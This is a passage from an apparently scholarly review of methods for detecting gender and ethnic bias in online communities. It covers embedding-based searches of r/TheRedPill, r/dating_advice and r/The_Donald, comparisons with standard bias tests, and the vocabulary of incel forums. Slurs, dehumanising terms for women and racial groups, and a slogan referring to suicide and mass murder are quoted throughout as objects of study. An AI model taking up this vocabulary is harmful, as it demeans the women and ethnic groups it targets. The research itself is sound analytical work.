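The journal version also automates choices that the researchers had made by eye. It keeps every word whose salience is at least four standard deviations above the average, which on The Red Pill left 216 words for women and 194 for men. It tries every possible number of clusters and picks the number with the best silhouette score, a measure of how much closer words are to their own cluster than to the next nearest one. It then ranks the clusters separately by the total frequency of their words, their average bias and their average sentiment. A moderator might use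 the frequency ranking to see what members talk about most, and the sentiment ranking to look for open hostility.

The clusters were very small, averaging 2.3 words for women and 1.9 for men. When a cluster has only two words, a label based on its most common category often depends on a single dictionary entry.

Before accepting a cluster, Ferrer-Aran and colleagues use WEAT to check that it is significantly closer to its own group words than the clusters from the other side are. They correct for the number of tests, but the check is close to circular. The method selected these words because they lie closer to one group, so a test for that closeness should nearly always succeed, as it did in all the reported comparisons on The Red Pill, r/atheism and Google News. The p-values therefore give little idea of how many clusters would disappear in a fresh sample of comments.

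### What the search found in the news

As a trial, both papers used the Google News embedding, which covers 3 million words and phrases and which Caliskan and colleagues had also tested. Ferrer and colleagues first repeated three of WEAT's gender tests on it and found the familiar stereotypes in all three. The p-value was about 0.001 for associating men with careers and women with family, 0.018 for men with maths and women with arts, and about 0.01 for men with science and women with arts.

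They then ran their own search on the same embedding. They took the 5,000 adjectives and nouns most biased toward each gender and sorted them into 750 clusters per gender. To compare the results with WEAT's, they matched WEAT's topics to USAS categories, such as "Kin" and "People" for family, and counted the clusters in each category.

| Topic | Clusters leaning towards women | Clusters leaning towards men |
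|---|---|---|
| Career | 24 | 38 |
| Family | 38 | 19 |
| Arts | 4 | 1 |
| Science and maths | 0 | 1 |

The journal version reported the same pattern from an analysis of fewer words. Men had twice as many career clusters as women, while women had three times as many family clusters and five times as many arts clusters. Men had three science and maths clusters, and women had one.

The evidence is good for family and career but weak for the rest. A single science cluster out of 750 is unlikely to persuade anyone who didn't already expect it. Ferrer-Aran and colleagues point out that a stereotype can be real without being among the strongest in the text, so a search for the strongest would miss it. The search therefore can't replace a predefined test when an auditor has a particular stereotype in mind.

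Some of the words are also gendered by definition. The women's career clusters included "chairwoman" and "manageress", and the family clusters included "niece" for women and "nephew" for men. These words would lean the same way in any English text, even if its writers were fair-minded. "Secretarial", another of the women's career words, is better evidence of a stereotype because its meaning doesn't refer to women.

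The known stereotypes account for only 125 of the 1,500 clusters in the conference version. Many of the others contain names, but appearance is also prominent. "Clothes and personal belongings" was the third most common category for women and the twentieth for men. "Judgement of appearance" was ninth for women and twenty-ninth for men. For men, "Warfare" came third and "Sports" seventh, and none of the women's clusters had either label. In the journal version, words such as "curvy", "voluptuous" and "gorgeous" appeared on the women's side.

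According to Ferrer-Aran and colleagues, nobody had previously tested this embedding for biases about physical appearance, although these gave smaller p-values than the career, family, arts, science and maths items. This is partly because the search picks words for their closeness to the women's words, whereas Caliskan and colleagues took theirs from psychology. The search's words should therefore give smaller p-values even if both stereotypes are equally strong. But the ranking of the categories shows the same pattern and doesn't depend on those p-values. Appearance is a familiar subject of stereotypes about women, yet the standard gender items contain nothing about it. A fixed list can therefore miss important biases even in mainstream text, where slang and unusual beliefs aren't the problem.

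### Whether the results are stable

Embeddings of small collections can change noticeably when a few documents are added or removed. If the themes also changed, an auditor's findings might depend on which documents happened to be in the sample. Ferrer and colleagues trained ten new embeddings of The Red Pill, each on a random half of the comments. They report that the differences between the category rankings for women and men stayed similar.

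In the journal version, Ferrer-Aran and colleagues trained four embeddings for each of their two forums, each on half the data, and compared the resulting categories with those from the full data. The overlap coefficient they used divides the number of shared categories by the length of the shorter list. On The Red Pill it averaged 0.83 for both women and men. If each list had 14 categories, the average in another of their comparisons, about 12 would be the same.

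This supports the categories, but not the individual words. "Gurian", for example, would occur about eight times in a typical half of the comments, too few to get an arrow. Clustering helps because a category can survive the loss of one of its words. Ferrer and colleagues also tried raising the minimum number of occurrences from 10 to 1,000, which cut the adjectives from 3,329 to 548. Of the 20 leading categories for the two genders, 13 remained, and 11 of those still leaned toward the same gender.

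Changing the window of neighbouring words or training for longer made little difference. Using 100 numbers per word instead of 200 changed the results more, as did lowering the salience threshold from four standard deviations to two, which lets in many less salient words. An auditor could use a lower threshold to look for less prominent biases, but the results would be less consistent.

Ferrer and colleagues conclude from the half-samples that the community shares the biases. The test can't establish that, because it splits the comments rather than the people who wrote them. Someone who wrote 10,000 comments would have about 5,000 in each half and could produce the same theme in both. Splitting by author would be a better test, and it would be easy because the data include authors' names.

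### Choices and dictionaries that remain

The method needs no list of traits, but the auditor still chooses the group words. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) examined 178 sets of these words from 18 well-known papers and found that 7 of the papers had reused sets from earlier work. To see how much the choice matters, they took several published lists of words for women and measured how close each was to a set of unpleasant words. The lists gave consistent results in an embedding trained on reviews of romance novels, but very different results in one trained on history and biography reviews. The results varied similarly in the Google News embedding. One of the lists was the eight-word set that Ferrer and colleagues used.

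The choice may matter more in a subculture, because its members can have their own words for the groups. If they use a neutral word such as "woman" in some contexts and a contemptuous one in others, an auditor who supplies only "woman" will measure only the milder part of their language. The contemptuous word may still turn up in the results as a word that leans towards women, but what members write around it won't count towards the women's average.

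The formula also compares exactly two groups. For gender, Ferrer and colleagues compared women with men, which they acknowledge leaves out everyone else. For ethnicity on r/The_Donald, they compared White surnames separately with Hispanic, Asian and Russian ones. Since the score is a difference, it removes whatever the two groups have in common. If members despised men and women equally, and in the same words, those words would score about zero.

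Word frequency causes a more technical problem. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) measured gender bias in the English Wikipedia with the same sixteen group words, then shuffled all its words and measured again. Shuffling destroys every real association, so the average bias should have been about zero for common and rare words alike. Instead, common words had a strong male bias in embeddings from word2vec and from GloVe, another popular program. Valentini and colleagues suggest this happens because some group words are more common than others. Wikipedia contains "he" 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times.

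This could especially affect the journal version, because salience favours common words, where the distortion was largest. On The Red Pill the distortion might even run the other way, since a forum about dating women could well contain "she" more often than "he". As the table above shows, the words that lean towards women there are much more common than those that lean towards men. Ferrer and colleagues take this to mean that members often use these words in contexts about women, but a distortion like the one Valentini and colleagues describe might produce some of the same pattern. Neither version reports a test on shuffled comments, which would show how much of the pattern comes from the distortion.

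Valentini and colleagues found no such dependence in a simpler measure that compares how often a word appears near each set of group words. An auditor can check this measure by counting. However, it would miss an association between two words that members use in the same way but never near each other, and its scores for rare words vary a lot by chance.

The software also makes mistakes with forum language. Ferrer and colleagues labelled the nouns and adjectives in 100 random comments from The Red Pill by hand and compared their labels with the program's. The labels matched for 81.3% of the nouns but only 71.1% of the adjectives, and a second program did worse. Besides "bumble", the list of most biased adjectives includes another noun, "unicorn", the members' word for an ideal woman who doesn't exist. These two errors are informative, but the program can also drop adjectives by mistake, and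 readers of the list wouldn't notice that they were missing.

The dictionaries used at the end of the process are a more serious concern, because they reintroduce mainstream expectations. USAS grew out of a lexicon of contemporary English, and its categories reflect how ordinary speakers classify things. Even in the journal version's analysis of Google News, USAS left 273 of the 508 clusters for women and 260 of the 552 for men unlabelled, and the chart of categories omits them. On a forum with its own vocabulary, the unlabelled clusters could be the most distinctive ones, and an auditor who reads only the chart would then miss them.

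The sentiment scores have the same problem. The program rates a word by its usual meaning, so it gave a positive score to The Red Pill's cluster of words around "casual". Ferrer-Aran and colleagues interpreted those words as part of talk about having casual relationships with as many women as possible.

People therefore have to interpret the clusters, as both papers say. Closeness in an embedding shows that two words occur in similar contexts, not why. *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman, 2022) gives the example of health occupations, which lie close to "unhealthy" because doctors and nurses work with ill people. Nobody would conclude that writers consider doctors unhealthy, but the same mistake is easy to make about a group one expects a forum to dislike. The *Language Bias Visualiser*, a web tool from the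 King's College project DADD, lets readers look up the words with their bias, frequency and sentiment, but they still have to go back to the comments to find out what members meant by them.

### What newer methods do better

Contextual models such as Google's language model BERT give each occurrence of a word its own arrow, which depends on the sentence. Lucy and colleagues used BERT to study 14 years of posts from the manosphere, the loose set of communities to which The Red Pill belongs. They placed mentions of people on scales between opposites, such as "lovable" and "detestable", and could read the sentences at either end. They could also replace a word for a woman with "person" and measure the sentence again, to separate what the writer says about her from the associations of the word itself.

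Lucy and colleagues relied much less on a few hand-picked group words. They compiled more than 6,600 words and phrases for people from glossaries, software and their own reading, and used the accompanying pronouns to estimate which ones refer to women. Their scales come from WordNet, a general dictionary database, in a version last updated in 2006, so a quality that matters only to one forum may have no scale. They also warn that BERT, which learned English from general text, may carry mainstream meanings into a community that uses the words differently. For this reason, Antoniak and Mimno still preferred in 2021 to train embeddings on the collection itself when it was small and specialised. A bias auditor may reasonably want to use the community's own embedding to find unfamiliar words and a contextual model to examine the sentences they occur in.

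More recent researchers mostly use language models to describe how two collections of text differ. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that word statistics can give understandable differences but may miss context. In studies of bias, the collections are usually texts written by a model, not posts by a community.

In *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, Pan, Raj and Zhu (2025) had language models write tens of thousands of short stories about characters of different genders, races and religions. A second model extracted descriptions of each character, such as "determined" or "struggles to communicate", and the researchers tested which ones varied with the character's group. Unlike Ferrer and colleagues, they then removed descriptions that belong to a group by definition, which would exclude words like "chairwoman". They checked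 samples of each step by hand and found that about 93% of the extracted descriptions and 98% of the decisions about definitions were correct. Their measure of distinctiveness is rather generous because it compares a group with whichever other group has the fewest mentions of a description, so the same description can count as distinctive of three groups out of four.

Desimone and Alonso Alemany (2026), in *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs*, improve how people read the results. They prompt a model to write pairs of texts about the same situation but different groups, for example a person with a disability and a person without one. Then they compare how often each phrase occurs in the two sets, after combining variants such as "faced obstacles" and "obstacles she had faced". Instead of a word list, experts get the passages with the highest concentration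 of one-sided phrases and judge whether they are harmful. Experts can then notice when a model keeps calling one group "inspiring" and the other "reliable", although neither word is negative. The ranking of passages could also work on forum comments, but the matched pairs could not, because members don't write the same comment twice with only the group changed.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) goes further and tests whether a bias changes decisions. It studied language models that decide on job, loan and university applications. Another model read 30 applications for each task and proposed features that might affect the decision. The researchers then used software to add and remove each feature in 766 to 2,500 applications and counted how often the decision changed. Besides gender and race, they found effects of Spanish fluency, English proficiency and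 formal writing, which earlier manual studies of these tasks had not covered. Because the method proposes features from a small sample and tests them on a much larger one, it largely avoids the circular check in the journal version of the Reddit method.

Changing one feature at a time requires a system that can be queried repeatedly, so the method can't be used on an archive of comments, though it could be useful for a language model trained on them. The search covers only the features that the proposing model suggests as plausible. If a forum's prejudice is missing from that model's training data, or appears there only under a different name, Arcuschin and colleagues would have no test for it.

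## The Red Pill forum: standard gender tests against an open search

Many of the biased words in the previous section came from r/TheRedPill. Ferrer and colleagues published results for this forum from three standard gender tests and from their own search, so the two kinds of audit can be compared on the same comments.

The forum opened on 25 October 2012, according to *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (2020). Members describe its subject as "sexual strategy in a culture increasingly lacking a positive identity for men" and claim that men are the disadvantaged sex. It had about 300,000 subscribers when Reddit quarantined it on 28 September 2018. Reddit hides quarantined forums from its searches and feeds, and visitors must accept a warning before entering.

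In a message quoted in *Reddit quarantined* (Copland, 2020), Reddit gave the moderators a "high degree of misogyny" as the reason for the quarantine and offered to lift it if they changed how they ran the forum. Instead, the moderators began directing members to their own website. Posts and comments fell from 38,344 in the two months before the quarantine to 18,409 in the two months after it. Reddit later banned several related forums, but r/TheRedPill is still only quarantined. Ferrer and colleagues analysed comments from 2012 to 2018, nearly all of which predate the quarantine.

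### What members believe

The manosphere contains several groups that disagree about what men should do. *The men and women, guys and girls of the 'manosphere'* (Krendel, 2020) follows media scholar Debbie Ging's classification, which includes men's rights activists, who think society systematically disadvantages men; Men Going Their Own Way, who avoid relationships with women; and pick-up artists, who try to sleep with as many women as possible. r/TheRedPill has a section for each. *Mapping the neo manosphere(s)* (Gerrand et al., 2025) draws on about 100 recent publications to update the account of the manosphere, reflecting political shifts and changes in its networks. The 2012–2018 comments therefore come from an earlier manosphere than today's.

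The forum's rules require would-be members to know 26 texts, totalling about 130,000 words, before they take part. According to a 2018 analysis by Shawn Van Valkenburgh, which Krendel summarises, the texts present ideas from evolutionary psychology, such as that men seek sex and women seek commitment, as scientific truths that feminists deny. They also teach that women exchange sex for men's resources, that feminism is a sexual strategy, and that men can love unconditionally but women can't.

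The same outlook includes the belief that women oppress men. Ferrer and colleagues take their account of it from a 2017 report by Alice Marwick and Rebecca Lewis, who describe a world view in which men must protect themselves against a "misandrist", or man-hating, culture. In *Drinking male tears*, Marwick and Caplan (2018) trace the word "misandry" from the manosphere into more mainstream circles. They argue that the word helps manosphere members portray feminism as a movement that hates and victimizes men.

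To study how ordinary members talk, Krendel collected about 70,000 words from the newest threads in each of the three sections, then analysed 427 sentences, a random tenth of those containing "woman", "girl", "man" or "guy". The sentences came from 219 people, about two each, so a few prolific posters can't explain what she found. Members treated women as sexual objects, called them dishonest and immoral, and portrayed them as wanting hostile behaviour from men. They portrayed men as victims of women and of institutions, and as unhappy and insecure as a result.

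### Three standard tests

Ferrer and colleagues ran the same three WEAT tests on the forum as on Google News. The test for associating men with careers and women with family gave a p-value of 0.013. They report p-values of 0.411 for associating men with science and maths, and 0.366 for associating women with the arts. But WEAT always contrasts two sets of trait words, so these two are probably the maths–arts and science–arts tests, which would both depend on the same eight arts words.

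They conclude that if the forum has gender biases, these are "of a particular kind" that predefined tests may not capture. The two high p-values are poor evidence for this, though it may be true. A p-value of 0.411 could mean that members don't hold the stereotype, or that sixteen words are too few to detect it.

Effect sizes would help to distinguish these explanations. Ferrer and colleagues don't give any, but a reader can estimate them from the p-values. Let s be the standard deviation of all 16 association scores. If the test divides the words at random into two sets of eight, the differences between the sets have a standard deviation of about

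s × √(1/8 + 1/8) = s/2

The effect size d is the real difference divided by s, so the real difference is about 2d of these standard deviations from zero. On a normal curve, a one-sided p-value of 0.05 corresponds to 1.64 standard deviations. The effect size must therefore be at least about 0.82 to reach significance, and the test would miss a true effect of that size about half the time.

| Test, as reported | p-value | Standard deviations from zero | Estimated effect size |
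|---|---|---|---|
| Men with careers, women with family | 0.013 | 2.23 | 1.11 |
| Men with science and maths | 0.411 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Women with the arts | 0.366 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

All three estimates are positive. If Ferrer and colleagues used the test as Caliskan and colleagues defined it, a reversed stereotype would have a p-value above 0.5. So these tests show no sign that the forum reverses mainstream stereotypes about science or the arts.

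The estimates don't establish that the forum holds the career stereotype more strongly than the other stereotypes. The estimates for careers and science differ by 1.0, but each has a standard error of about 0.5, so the difference has a standard error of about 0.71. If the two effects were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six.

The word lists are also badly suited to a dating forum. Members probably have little reason to write "algebra", "sculpture" or "astronomy", and rare words get unreliable vectors. Some of the more common words are likely to mean something else there. "Chemistry", on the science list, mostly means attraction when people discuss dates. "Numbers", on the maths list, may refer to phone numbers, and "drama", on the arts list, often means a quarrel. The family list has fewer such problems, since "marriage", "children" and "parents" keep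 their usual meanings in talk about relationships. This alone could explain why only the career and family test reached significance.

### What the open search found

In the journal version of the search, Ferrer-Aran and colleagues labelled 26.3% of the clusters leaning towards women as concerning sexual relationships, 12.3% as clothes and judgements of appearance, and 7% as objects. Of the clusters leaning towards men, 33% were personal names, 15.8% concerned power, 14% violence or crime, and 10.5% warfare. The most common word in the most frequent cluster was "sex" for women and "redpill" for men. Other prominent clusters for men contained "leader", "genius", "killing" and "beat". Ferrer-Aran and colleagues conclude that members treat women as objects and describe men in terms of power and strength.

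These percentages appear to be based on 57 clusters for women and 57 for men, probably the ones that the USAS dictionary could label. The search produced 93 clusters for women, but no whole number of clusters out of 93 comes to 26.3%, while all three percentages for each gender fit a total of 57. If that is right, the sexual theme consists of 15 clusters, or about 35 words at the average cluster size, and the chart leaves out 36 of the women's clusters and 45 of the men's.

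The results of the conference version, which used only adjectives, partly match those of the journal version. Its three most common labels for women were anatomy, sexual relationships and judgements of appearance, and its most common label for men was power. But warfare and violence were not among its ten most common labels for men, so those themes seem to come from the nouns and verbs that the journal version added.

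The conference version's rankings make small differences look large. "Power, organizing" ranked 1st for men and 61st for women. But when Ferrer and colleagues varied the number of clusters, the ten most common labels together covered only 22 to 30% of the clusters on average. With 45 clusters for each gender, that would be 10 to 14 clusters shared among ten labels. A label could rank first with two or three clusters, while a label with one cluster ranked near the bottom.

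The names are also weaker evidence than their share suggests. One cluster contains both "trump" and "obama", which Ferrer-Aran and colleagues connect with leadership. An equally simple explanation is that members mention more famous men than famous women. A study of British English that Krendel cites found that newspapers also present men as individuals more often than they do women.

### Ordinary words in unfamiliar uses

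The search found words that an outsider would be unlikely to list as trait words. Members use "plate" for a person, usually a woman, whom someone keeps for sex, and "unicorn" for the ideal woman. General sentiment dictionaries and toxicity classifiers are unlikely to flag either word.

Some of these words are stronger evidence of prejudice than others. "Plate" is demeaning by definition, since it describes a person as an object that someone uses. "Unicorn" depends on the belief that no real woman lives up to the ideal. "Casual" has its ordinary meaning, and is suspect only because of the surrounding talk of sleeping with as many women as possible. On another forum, two people who both want a casual relationship could use the word in the same way.

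"Commitment" and "exclusive" are similarly hard to interpret. Both appeared in positive clusters leaning towards women, but Ferrer-Aran and colleagues relate them to complaints about promiscuity and to the forum's evolutionary theories about women's loyalty. They draw this connection from an earlier study of the forum by J. B. Mountford. A reader without that background could easily mistake "commitment" for a compliment.

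Ho's *Understanding Hate Speech on Reddit through Text Clustering* found another private meaning with a different method, which grouped words that appeared in the same posts and comments in November and December 2017. One group included "test", "frame" and "pass". Members believe that women provoke men to test their temperament, and that a man passes by keeping his "frame", or composure. None of these words needs to be strongly associated with women, so a search that scores words one at a time could miss the prejudice in the theory that connects them.

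### News, a milder dating forum and the same themes

Journalists also write about women's looks and men's power, so Ferrer and colleagues' results for r/TheRedPill show what is distinctive about it only when compared with results for text by people who don't share its ideology. Google News provides one comparison, and r/dating_advice provides another on nearly the same subject. That forum had 908,000 members, and its rules prohibit sexist remarks and discourage pick-up artists' jargon. Ferrer and colleagues analysed 1.36 million comments that 158,758 people wrote there between 2011 and 2018.

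The table gives each label's rank among the clusters for women, then its rank among those for men.

| Label | Google News | r/TheRedPill | r/dating_advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement of appearance | 9 / 29 | 3 / 40 | 6 / 2 |
| Anatomy and physiology | 5 / 11 | 1 / 25 | outside both top tens |
| Intimate or sexual relationships | outside both top tens | 2 / 30 | outside both top tens |
| Power, organizing | 8 / 4 | 61 / 1 | 51 / 3 |
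| Warfare | none / 3 | outside both top tens | outside both top tens |

The comparison is rough because the news analysis included nouns and sorted far more words. Even so, it suggests that power is not a special theme of r/TheRedPill. The power label leans towards men almost as strongly on r/dating_advice, where moderators remove sexist remarks, and it leans slightly towards men in the news.

Appearance is also a theme in mainstream text. Ferrer-Aran and colleagues found that "slut", "skanky" and "bitchy" leaned towards women in Google News, while "hero" and "squad" leaned towards men, though they judge the news to be less strongly biased than the forum. Krendel cites similar results from the British National Corpus, a 100-million-word collection whose writers more often described women as attractive, emotional or as sexual partners, and described men as strong, powerful and responsible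 for violence and crime.

The sexual theme is the best candidate for a real difference. It came second for women on r/TheRedPill but was outside the top ten in the other two collections. The subject of dating can't fully explain this, because r/dating_advice is also about dating. An interest in casual sex might explain much of it, though, and wouldn't by itself amount to prejudice. The contemptuous words, such as "plate" and "slut", and the sentences Krendel read are stronger evidence of prejudice.

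The r/dating_advice results are more surprising because they show a bias against men on a forum that welcomes everyone. Few auditors would have predicted this bias, and none of the three standard gender tests could have detected it. The clusters leaning towards women mostly looked neutral, such as "okcupid, bumble", two dating services. Those leaning towards men included "irresponsible, erratic, unreliable, impulsive", "narcissistic, misogynistic, egotistical, arrogant" and a longer cluster containing "pathetic" and "foolish". The label for good and bad evaluations ranked 1st for men and 14th for women, with an average sentiment of −0.165.

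Ferrer and colleagues call this a significant negative bias towards men. But people come to an advice forum with problems, and an embedding doesn't record who is speaking. A woman describing an abusive boyfriend, a man who calls himself pathetic and a stranger who despises men would all move the same words towards men. Another of the men's clusters, "miserable, depressed", could reflect sympathy. The British National Corpus also links men with violence, so some of the result is less surprising than it looks. The result is worth investigating, but someone would have to read the comments to find out whether it reflects prejudice.

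### The belief that men are oppressed

Ferrer and colleagues gave the belief that women oppress men as an example of a bias that contradicts common opinion, but neither version of the search reports oppression or victimhood as a theme on r/TheRedPill. The closest result is "cuck", an insult for a man whom members consider weak, which appears in the most frequent of the negative clusters for men. Following earlier research, Ferrer-Aran and colleagues interpret the word as related to power struggles between men.

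The power theme could fit the belief or contradict it. Words such as "leader" would lean towards men if members thought men were in charge, but also if they thought men had lost control and should regain it. Ho found that members talk more about what an "alpha male" is, and who doesn't qualify, than about how to become one. "Killing" could likewise lean towards men because members see them as killers or as victims.

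Part of the difficulty comes from how word2vec learns. For each word, it records which others occur within a few places on either side, but not their order. Consider two invented sentences:

- Women oppress men.
- Men oppress women.

In both sentences, the neighbours of "oppress" are "women" and "men", so both push its arrow in the same direction despite their opposite meanings. A forum full of the first sentence and a forum full of the second could give "oppress" the same bias score, probably near zero. The method might still detect the belief if members regularly used "oppressor" in place of "woman", as in the invented example used to explain WEAT. It is much less suited to detecting a belief about what one group does to another.

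WEAT would have the same problem if an auditor added "oppressor" and "victim" to its trait words, because it uses the same word vectors. A better test would record who does what to whom, for instance by counting how often women are the subject and men the object of verbs such as "exploit". Krendel designed her close reading partly to do this, recording which group acted and which was acted upon.

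Krendel, McGlashan and Koller (2022), in *The representation of gendered social actors across five manosphere communities on Reddit*, found the belief in a larger sample. They collected comments on the 200 most popular posts from each of five forums, 10.9 million words in total, nearly 3 million of them from r/TheRedPill. They looked for words that regularly occurred near "women", "girls", "men" and "guys" in all five. When discussing dating and sex, members treated women as objects with little say. When discussing society, they portrayed women as violent towards men and privileged over them. A list of themes could easily include the first portrayal and omit the second.

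Other measurements suggest that members state the belief in only a small part of what they write. Ho estimates that about 6% of the forum's text consists of theories about men, women and feminism. Copland searched for 1,168 misogynistic terms from a dictionary that other researchers had compiled partly from manosphere slang. In the two months before the quarantine, 24.8% of posts and comments contained at least one of these terms, but only 3.1% contained one from the category "flipping the narrative", which, judging by its name, covers claims that men are the real victims. A belief can be central to a community even if members don't state it often, especially if newcomers have to read 26 texts that explain it before they join in. A search that favours frequent words will rank such a belief below everyday talk about sex.

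Krendel's sampling may also have made the belief more prominent than it is on the forum as a whole. She took roughly equal amounts of text from each section, though some were more active than others. The pick-up section produced its share in 73 days, the men's rights section in 315, and Men Going Their Own Way in 414. If she used every recent thread, the pick-up section produced about four to six times as much text per day as either of the others. Advice on sex would therefore dominate an embedding of all the comments, and complaints about society would count for less. Only 12 of the 1,354 posters she counted wrote in all three sections.

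The quarantine may also have increased the talk of victimhood. Some of Krendel's threads date from the weeks just after it, when, as Copland describes, moderators and members denounced it as an attack on men. But the quarantine can't be the whole explanation, because others of her threads date from 2017, and Ho found theories hostile to feminism in comments from that year.

The belief that women rule over men is therefore well documented, though mainly by people who read the comments. It is also the strongest reason to think that the forum's bias differs in kind from the mainstream's. The themes of women's looks and men's power also appear in newspapers, but the standard gender tests include nothing that corresponds to this belief. Krendel and colleagues nevertheless describe the manosphere's ideology as a more extreme version of mainstream discourse, which could reabsorb it. The spread of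 the word "misandry" beyond the manosphere is an example of this exchange, and it fits Fine and Kleinman's view that a subculture's ideas don't stay within one group of people.

### r/The_Donald, where the bias was easy to predict

Ferrer and colleagues also searched r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump that Reddit banned in June 2020. They used 13.1 million comments that 240,666 people wrote in 2015 and 2016. Their group words were 20 common surnames each for White, Hispanic, Asian and Russian people.

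"Undocumented", "undeported" and "illegal" were among the adjectives most biased towards Hispanic names. "Crime, law and order" was the fourth most common cluster label for Hispanic names and did not appear for White names. "General ethics", which included words such as "deportable" and "unscrupulous" for Hispanic names, ranked second for them and 25th for White names. The most biased adjectives had an average sentiment of −0.043 for Hispanic names and 0.002 for White names (p = 0.024). The corresponding differences for Asian and Russian names were not significant.

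Anyone who had followed Trump's campaign could have predicted an association between Hispanic people and illegal immigration, and an auditor could have tested for it with a list of crime words and Hispanic surnames. The open search was not needed to find this theme, but it did find the words used to express it. "Undeported" is unlikely to appear on any standard list, and it is more revealing than "illegal" because it implies that the person should have been deported.

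Another problem is that the surnames include Cruz and Castro. In 2016, many comments with those names would have been about Ted Cruz, Trump's main rival for the Republican nomination, or Fidel Castro, the former Cuban leader. Words such as "unscrupulous" and "undemocratic" may partly reflect opinions of these two men. Cruz and Castro are only two of the 20 surnames and would hardly explain "undocumented" or "deportable", but Ferrer and colleagues could have checked their effect by repeating the search without them.

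The choice of groups limited the search even more. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* describes r/The_Donald as known especially for racist and Islamophobic posts. Ferrer and colleagues had a list of words for Islam, which they used on r/atheism, but their published analysis of r/The_Donald compares only surnames, so it does not measure Islamophobia there.

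## Incel forums: prejudices about looks, race and women in a private vocabulary

"Incel" is short for "involuntary celibate", and nearly everyone who posts on incel forums is a heterosexual man who says he cannot find a partner. Members constantly rank men by height, face and ethnicity, in words most outsiders don't know. An audit that compares women with men can't show these rankings.

### From a support project to men-only forums

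A Canadian woman studying in Toronto, known online as Alana, coined the term "incel" in 1997 because she wanted a space for men and women who were struggling to find romance (Whittaker, Costello and Thomas, 2024, *Predicting harm among incels (involuntary celibates)*). She stopped maintaining her website around 2000. A later forum, IncelSupport, welcomed both sexes and banned misogynistic posts, while another, love-shy.com, had looser moderation and mostly male users. From the mid-2000s, men with fatalistic and anti-feminist views came to dominate incel discussion.

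Reddit's first incel forum, r/ForeverAlone, dates from 2010. A harsher one, r/incels, opened in 2014 and grew quickly from mid-2016. It had about 40,000 members when Reddit banned it on 7 November 2017 for inciting violence against women. Some members moved to r/Braincels, which Reddit banned in September 2019. Others went to incels.is, an independent site that opened within hours of the first ban and doesn't allow women to join.

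The bans did little to change how members wrote. Gothard, Dewhurst and colleagues found in *The incel lexicon* (2021) that activity surged on a replacement forum each time Reddit closed the previous one, and that many typical words returned to their earlier frequency. Gillett and Suzor studied how people on these forums discussed moderation in *Incels on Reddit* (2021), and concluded that the threat of a ban alone is unlikely to change a forum's culture.

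### Where incels differ from the rest of the manosphere

Horta Ribeiro, Blackburn and colleagues (2020) collected 28.8 million posts from six independent forums and 51 subreddits for *The Evolution of the Manosphere Across the Web*. Pick-up artists and men's rights activists dominated the manosphere until about 2011. The Red Pill and Men Going Their Own Way grew from 2012 to 2016, and incels and Men Going Their Own Way became prominent after that.

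Men's rights activists and Men Going Their Own Way blame society for men's problems, while pick-up artists and incels trace them to men themselves. Pick-up artists think a man can fix them by learning technique, but incels mostly think he can't. *Jointly modelling the evolution of social structure and language in online communities* (de Kock, 2024) cites incels' contempt for pick-up artists' efforts, and criticism by Men Going Their Own Way of activists who still hope for reform.

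These men's groups share members to very different degrees. In 2012, 87% of people who commented in subreddits for Men Going Their Own Way also commented in men's rights subreddits. Of the newer groups, incels shared the fewest members with the others in their early years, so an auditor shouldn't assume that results for The Red Pill apply to incels.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also measured hostility in two ways, and the results conflict. The first measure was Perspective's "severe toxicity" score, which reacts less to friendly swearing than the score used in the study of political forums. It averaged about 0.2 on incel subreddits when Reddit banned r/incels, and about 0.3 on the new site. The second was the density of words from a misogyny lexicon that Farrell and colleagues had published in 2019, and this was similar in both places. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had removed the lexicon's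 categories for racism, homophobia and physical violence, so it could not detect an increase in any of them. Although the lexicon was made specifically for the manosphere, it also gave similar values for ordinary Reddit comments and for Rooshv, a forum that the Southern Poverty Law Center had listed as misogynistic by 2012.

### The black pill

Incels call their central belief the black pill. *Why I Took the Blackpill* (2026) defines it as the belief that romantic success depends on traditionally masculine good looks, which a man inherits and can't meaningfully change. Whittaker and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which about 95% of incels accepted it.

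In this theory, people fall into three tiers. Very attractive men and women, called Chads and Stacys, can choose any partner. Average people, or "normies", come next, and incels are at the bottom. Members often claim that 80% of women pursue the most attractive 20% of men. The Red Pill's followers also believe that women hold the power, but they expect a man who understands this to do better, while followers of the black pill expect nothing to help. In a common slogan, "cope, rope or go ER", the only options left are to put up with it, commit suicide, or commit mass murder like Elliot Rodger, who killed six people in California in 2014.

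Much of this ranking exaggerates mainstream prejudice instead of reversing it. People outside these forums also prefer tall, handsome men, and racial hierarchies are much older than the internet. The claim that looks determine a person's whole worth is more unusual. *Identity Construction in a Misogynist Incels Forum* (Yoder, Perry and colleagues, 2023) describes members as adding many new measurements of appearance to old hierarchies.

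### Words made from parts

Members coin words by combining a small number of parts. The most common is "-cel", taken from "incel", which they attach to whatever they think keeps a man single. A "shortcel" is short and a "mentalcel" is mentally ill. "Currycel" and "ricecel" are racist terms for South Asian and East Asian incels, and a "whitecel" is a white incel. Other words mark who counts as an incel. A "truecel" is a genuine one, a "fakecel" is an impostor and a "volcel" is celibate by choice. Yoder and colleagues found more than 1,500 words containing "cel" on incels.is, many of them names for kinds of incel.

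Members call women "femoids", from "female humanoid", often shortened to "foids". They also add "-oid" to words for other people, as in "brownoid" and "normoid". To "mog" someone is to dominate him, usually in looks. The suffix "-maxx" means to improve something, so to "looksmaxx" is to work on one's appearance.

Ordinary words can also express contempt. *The Radicalization Pipeline* (2026) lists "toilet" as an incel term for a woman. As with The Red Pill's "plate", there would be no reason to put such a common word on a general hate-speech list.

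### Comparing word ranks

Researchers have tried several ways of compiling this vocabulary. Gothard and colleagues compared 3.57 million comments from r/incels, r/Braincels and r/ShortCels with 2.08 million random Reddit comments. They ranked the words in each collection by frequency, with 1 for the commonest, and calculated how much each word contributed to the difference between the rankings:

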